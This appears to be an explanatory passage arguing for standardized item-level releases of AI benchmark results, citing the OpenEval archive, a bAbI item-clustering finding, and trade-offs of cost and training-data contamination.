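The most useful addition is a record of each model's answer to each item. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that releasing such records should be the norm, with the item's content, the exact input and settings, the model's response and the score. The accompanying archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

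Such records can expose problems that an overall score would not show. One section of bAbI, an older reasoning test, asks questions such as which animal a character fears, and the answer should follow from stated facts. When the researchers grouped its items by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the answer words. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" formed their own group. The models therefore probably differed partly in their tendency to name certain animals, which has nothing to do with deduction.

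The extra work for one benchmark is modest. The models have already produced the answers, so the files only need to be converted to a common format, checked and uploaded. Twenty models on a 1,000-item test produce 20,000 rows. The position paper acknowledges that a shared archive takes more work and money, because someone has to coordinate contributors and pay for storage for years.

Contamination is a more serious objection, since published questions and responses can enter training data. The paper argues that developers can filter out items they know about, and that builders can hold some questions back, check who requests access or delay the release. Filtering depends on developers choosing to do it. For a secret test, a safer compromise is to publish only an identifier for each item and whether each model got it right. Outsiders could then recalculate every score after items are deleted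 without seeing the questions, although they would have to rely on the builder for any corrections to the answer key.
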